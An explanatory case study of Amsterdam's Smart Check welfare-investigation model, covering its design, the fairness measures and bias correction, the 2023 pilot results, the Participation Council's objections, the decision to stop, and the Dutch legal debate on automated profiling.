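Amsterdam consulted outside experts and welfare recipients about Smart Check (Slimme Check in Dutch), a model the city built itself to pick out welfare applications for investigation. Officials remained in charge of every decision the model influenced. The city tried the model on live applications in 2023 and abandoned it that November because the city could not rule out discrimination.

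Before Smart Check, a caseworker reviewed each application and passed doubtful ones to investigators, who could request bank records, summon the applicant or visit her home. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by three newsrooms, reports that more than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. Applicants might be waiting for money they needed while they were investigated. The city wanted to conduct fewer investigations and find real problems in a larger share of them. It also wanted to keep people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much welfare has to repay the excess. Officials projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

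### How Smart Check worked

The model used 15 characteristics, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them, such as postal codes. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, so the model learned to predict which applications city staff would consider "investigation worthy", a label that covered errors as well as fraud. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the technical analysis behind the joint investigation, notes that the city admitted the label was open to interpretation.

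The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that calculates a score by adding up separate contributions from the applicant's characteristics. An official could see, for example, that an applicant's four addresses had raised her score more than her savings had. But the official could not tell from an individual score whether honest applicants from one group move more often than those from another.

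Smart Check flagged any application that scored above 0.56. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, one employee then checked whether the application needed an investigation, a second investigated and gave advice, and a third made the decision. Staff could also refer applications that the model had not flagged.

*Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering* (Çapkurt, 2025) describes the checklist of six questions that the first of these employees worked through. One was whether the three data points that most affected the score clearly indicated a problem. Others concerned the applicant's income and assets, residence status and any supported housing. The city also trained staff to avoid automation bias. These reviewers knew much more than the officials in the national childcare benefits affair, who did not know why a model had selected a claim.

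Çapkurt, a legal scholar and vice-chair of a committee that advised the city on the model, thinks a flag was probably not a solely automated decision under the SCHUFA ruling, because the reviewer had real discretion. Applicants could read about the model on the application form and opt out. Nobody opted out, but this is weak evidence that they approved, because people who need welfare may worry that opting out will look suspicious.

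### The advice before the pilot

The consulting firm Deloitte, the city's data protection officer and the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission approved the project. The Commission closely resembles the expert committees that the Council of Europe recommends. It advises on algorithms and digital human rights, usually in public, under the Gemeente Amsterdam's *Reglement van de Commissie Persoonsgegevens Amsterdam* (2021). *De Commissie Persoonsgegevens Amsterdam* (Janssen, 2025) describes it as an independent group of legal, ethical and technical specialists, and cites advice on the welfare model from May 2023. According to the city, the pilot had already begun by then.

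The Participation Council, by contrast, wanted the city to stop the experiment. It had up to 15 members, who were benefit recipients, advocates and representatives of interest groups. Officials presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021, about two years after design work began, and returned for two more meetings. In March 2022 the council advised that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued".

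Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, gives the council's reasons. The officials' reasons below come mainly from the public register, which the city updated for the pilot in 2023.

| Issue | Participation Council | City officials |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | It is discriminatory to treat characteristics such as year of birth as signs of fraud | The corrected model treats almost all groups more equally than caseworkers do |
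| Proportionality | Only about 3% of applications are fraudulent, too few to justify processing everyone's data this way | Better selection means fewer needless investigations and fewer unlawful payments |
| Control | The city uses algorithms on citizens without transparency or democratic control | The model shows which data led to a flag, and the city documents all of them |

In response, the team removed age and other variables and continued the project. The project manager, Paul de Koning, doubted that the whole council would ever have supported Smart Check and said there was "too much emotion" in the group. But two of the council's three objections were to the project itself, so removing variables did not answer them. The third objection remained especially strong. Elected city councillors learned of the model only in March 2023, the month officials had set for the start of the pilot.

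### The bias test and the correction

In May 2022 the team ran its first model on applications from the previous year. Specialists re-examined the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The team also tested the caseworkers for bias, which agencies rarely do, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

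Whether a model is fair depends on the measure. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those with nothing wrong | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share with nothing wrong among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

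By the last measure, the model disadvantaged Dutch applicants, because a larger share of the flags against them was mistaken. The city chose the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

Under that choice, a model can count as fair even if non-Dutch applicants with nothing wrong in their applications are more likely to be flagged than Dutch ones. The figures imply that about 53% of Dutch applicants in the data had nothing wrong with their applications, compared with 40% of non-Dutch applicants. If the model wrongly flagged 15% of all applicants in each group, it would meet the city's definition of fairness, but a Dutch applicant with nothing wrong would have a 28% chance of being flagged (15 out of 53) and a non-Dutch applicant a 37% chance (15 out of 40). The difference between 53% and 40% may also partly reflect whom staff distrusted in the past, since their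 judgements supplied the labels.

To correct the bias, the team changed how much each past case counted in training. Problem cases counted less if the applicant had a non-Western nationality and more if it was Western. The team did the reverse for cases without a problem. The model then learned a weaker link between problems and the circumstances common among non-Western applicants.

This almost eliminated the gap by nationality on the old applications. Internal tests also showed that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the team did not try to correct any other bias, and the correction widened a gap that the city had not examined, between full-time parents and other applicants.

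Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that equal treatment of large groups could hide unequal treatment of smaller ones, such as women with a migration background. The city's pilot was probably too small to show whether this happened. Dividing the applicants by gender, nationality, parenthood and two age bands would have produced 16 groups of about 100 people, each with perhaps a dozen wrong flags.

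### The pilot of 2023

Smart Check was supposed to flag fewer people than caseworkers had, but between April and August 2023 it flagged 408 of the 1,582 applications it scored, or 26%. Caseworkers had previously flagged about 7% of people, according to Lighthouse Reports, which would have meant about 110 applications. The comparison is rough, and reviewers could still dismiss a flag before a full investigation.

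The biases had also changed direction. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others. Applicants with children also faced a greater risk.

Accounts differ on whether the model selected applications for investigation better than caseworkers did. Openresearch.amsterdam states that the model appeared to perform better and produced fewer false positives. Lighthouse Reports found mostly an increase in investigations, with hardly any improvement in the chance of finding a problem. The two sources may be measuring different things. Suppose caseworkers flagged 110 applications and were wrong about 60, while the model flagged 408 and was wrong about 204. The share of mistaken flags would fall from 55% to 50%, but more than three times as many people would face a needless check.

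The city could not settle the question with its own data, because the model had replaced the caseworkers' selection during the pilot. It could have let caseworkers select from a random half of the applications and compared the results.

### How a model can pass on old cases and fail on new ones

Smart Check was trained on cases that staff had already chosen to investigate. More than half of these were "investigation worthy", a far higher share than among ordinary applicants. A score that indicated a probable problem in the training data therefore indicated a much lower probability of one in the pilot.

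The size of this effect is easy to estimate if the two populations differ only in how common problems are. Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not, and the correction is:

new odds = old odds × (odds of a problem among new applicants ÷ odds of a problem in the training data)

A score of 0.56 corresponds to odds of 0.56/0.44, or 1.27. If half of the training cases had a problem, the odds of a problem in the training data were 1. If 7% of new applicants have one, their odds are 0.07/0.93, or 0.075. Adjusting the score's odds for this lower rate gives about 0.096, a probability of 9%. To flag only people who were at least 56% likely to have a problem, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94. The true share of problem applications is uncertain, since 7% is only the share that caseworkers flagged. Still, the calculation shows how a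 threshold that is reasonable on old data can produce far too many flags on new data.

A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags, but would not necessarily have removed the new bias. The team had corrected the model to close a gap in one set of old applications. If the gap was smaller among new applicants, the same correction would have been too large and put Dutch applicants at a disadvantage. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has established the cause.

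City staff also decided which flags were mistaken. If they cleared women more readily after checking their papers, women would appear to be wrongly flagged more often, whether the model or a caseworker had selected them. This could help explain why the model in the pilot and the caseworkers before it showed bias in the same directions.

Chance may also have contributed. Suppose again that 204 flags were wrong, and that half of the applicants were women. A 22% gap would mean that the model wrongly flagged about 112 women and 92 men. A model with no gender bias would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, in roughly one pilot out of seven.

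### The decision to stop

In early November 2023, de Zwart advised the city to end the project. He argued that it carried an inevitable risk of automating unequal treatment and that the city had not shown that it needed the model enough to justify that risk. De Koning and others on the team wanted about 12 more months of testing. In late November, the alderman for social affairs, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the project, and on 17 April 2024 the city council agreed with his decision. The city estimates it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

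Groot Wassink's reason was that the city could not exclude bias "with certainty". Çapkurt objects that nobody can, and that the question is how much bias is acceptable. She is right about the standard. The caseworkers could not meet it either, and the city went back to them even though its own test had found them biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision".

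Still, stopping the trial was reasonable on the evidence. The model flagged more people than intended, and the city could not show that it selected them better or more fairly. A longer trial would have exposed more applicants to investigations to improve a tool with no clear benefit.

### Did the safeguards work?

The outcome was arguably a success for careful testing. The city said in advance what the model had to achieve, measured whether it did, and stopped within months when it did not. It also gave journalists the model and ran their tests on data it could not legally share. By contrast, the Dutch benefits agency used its risk model for years, and Robodebt continued long after officials had good reason to doubt it. If the projected savings had been real, Smart Check would have recovered its cost in about three months, so trying it was not obviously a waste.

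The Participation Council's members could reply that they had given the city good reasons to stop more than a year before the pilot. When they objected, the city had paid for some of the development, but it could have avoided the remaining cost and the live trial. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, said the possibility of a discriminatory system was "precisely one of the reasons" for the council's opposition.

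The council objected to the use of age, which the team removed, but it did not predict the biases involving gender, nationality and parenthood that appeared in the pilot. The city needed tests to find these. The pilot therefore supported the council's general distrust more than its specific criticism of the variables.

Its argument about proportionality is stronger because it did not depend on the pilot. If 3% of the 1,582 applications were fraudulent, there were about 47 such cases. Even if the model had flagged all of them, 361 of the 408 people it flagged, or 88%, would not have committed fraud. Officials could answer that the model also looked for honest mistakes, which can leave people in debt, but then they should have asked whether a phone call or a clearer form would prevent those mistakes with less intrusion. The safeguards helped the city judge whether the model was fair enough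 to use, but they came too late to inform the decision to build it.

### What experts and applicants could each contribute

Experts could judge things that most benefit recipients could not, such as whether the training data resembled ordinary applicants, which fairness measure suited the purpose and whether the pilot was large enough. The project had serious weaknesses on all three points despite approval from three expert bodies. Other experts were more critical. Sennay Ghebreab, whose university laboratory the city also consulted, warned that the model would inherit biases from past investigations, and de Zwart opposed the project altogether. An organisation's choice of experts, and whether it asks them to improve a project or to judge if it should exist, can matter as much as their expertise.

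Applicants know how an investigation affects them. A statistician may count a mistaken flag as one error, but for the applicant it can mean a stranger inspecting her home and weeks of worry about the rent. Van der Vliet described the council's question as "is it to my advantage or disadvantage?" Mantelero likewise argues that affected people may see harms that specialists overlook. Affected people can also say that the city has chosen the wrong problem. Members of the council and other advocates were more concerned about the cost of living, the duty to document every change in circumstances, and the city's distrust of recipients.

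When the people a system will score reject it as a whole, elected politicians should decide whether to continue and explain their decision. Recipients should not necessarily have a veto, because taxpayers also have an interest in correct payments and a council of 15 may not speak for all 35,000 people on welfare. In Amsterdam, though, the project team made the decision in practice. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Citizen panel* later presented the council's "valuable input" as an example of participation in AI projects, even though the council had advised the city to stop.

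### Amsterdam and the Netherlands since 2023

The city abolished the Participation Council in January 2024. *Intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024) attributes this to an evaluation that found the system was not working properly, and does not mention Smart Check. A new advisory council with up to 12 seats has replaced it. *Wijziging van de Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025) reserves at least six seats for clients or their organisations. Others can go to former clients, professionals and volunteers, so one body now combines experience of welfare with outside expertise. The Personal Data Commission continues its work, and Janssen recommends it as a model for national government, which set up its own committee on data use in 2024.

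Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, said in 2025 that Amsterdam would not use AI to evaluate welfare applications again. The city had promised a report on human bias in the process but had postponed it several times by June 2025, according to the Pulitzer Center. The delay matters more now that the city has evidence that its caseworkers treat groups unequally.

National bodies have disagreed about whether such models need a specific law. The SCHUFA ruling prompted the dispute, not Smart Check. In March 2024 the Dutch state's lawyers advised that choosing someone for an extra check because of a risk profile was probably a solely automated decision, which would have made much of the government's profiling unlawful. The data protection authority took a more permissive view in October, in Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten*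 (2024). As Çapkurt summarises it, a public body needs no specific law if it meets five conditions:

- It has examined and addressed the risk of discrimination beforehand.
- It checks periodically whether discrimination occurs anyway.
- The selection has consequences only after meaningful human involvement.
- The selection does not automatically have other significant effects.
- The people concerned can find out about the profiling.

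The cabinet accepted this advice in December 2024. Çapkurt considers the advice partly mistaken because checking for discrimination and informing people, though important duties, do not determine whether a computer made the decision. She also thinks the authority pays too much attention to what an official knows about the algorithm and too little to how the score changes what the official does. Human rights law may also require a sufficiently precise legal basis for profiling, even when a human decides.

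Smart Check came close to meeting the five conditions, apart from the doubt about discrimination. But none of the conditions would have required the city to consult the Participation Council or answer its argument about proportionality, and a welfare office could follow all of the authority's advice without speaking to any recipients.

Amsterdam still uses other algorithms. In October 2023, after the Smart Check pilot but before the decision to drop the model, the Gemeente Amsterdam (2023) wrote that giving up algorithms would be neither possible nor desirable. According to the Algorithm Register's *Discharge advice tool* entry, the city has used an algorithm since July 2025 to identify which requests from people on low incomes qualify for relief from municipal taxes, and an official always makes the final decision. The tool helps only residents who have already asked for relief, while De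 Zwart had suggested a more ambitious algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have never applied.
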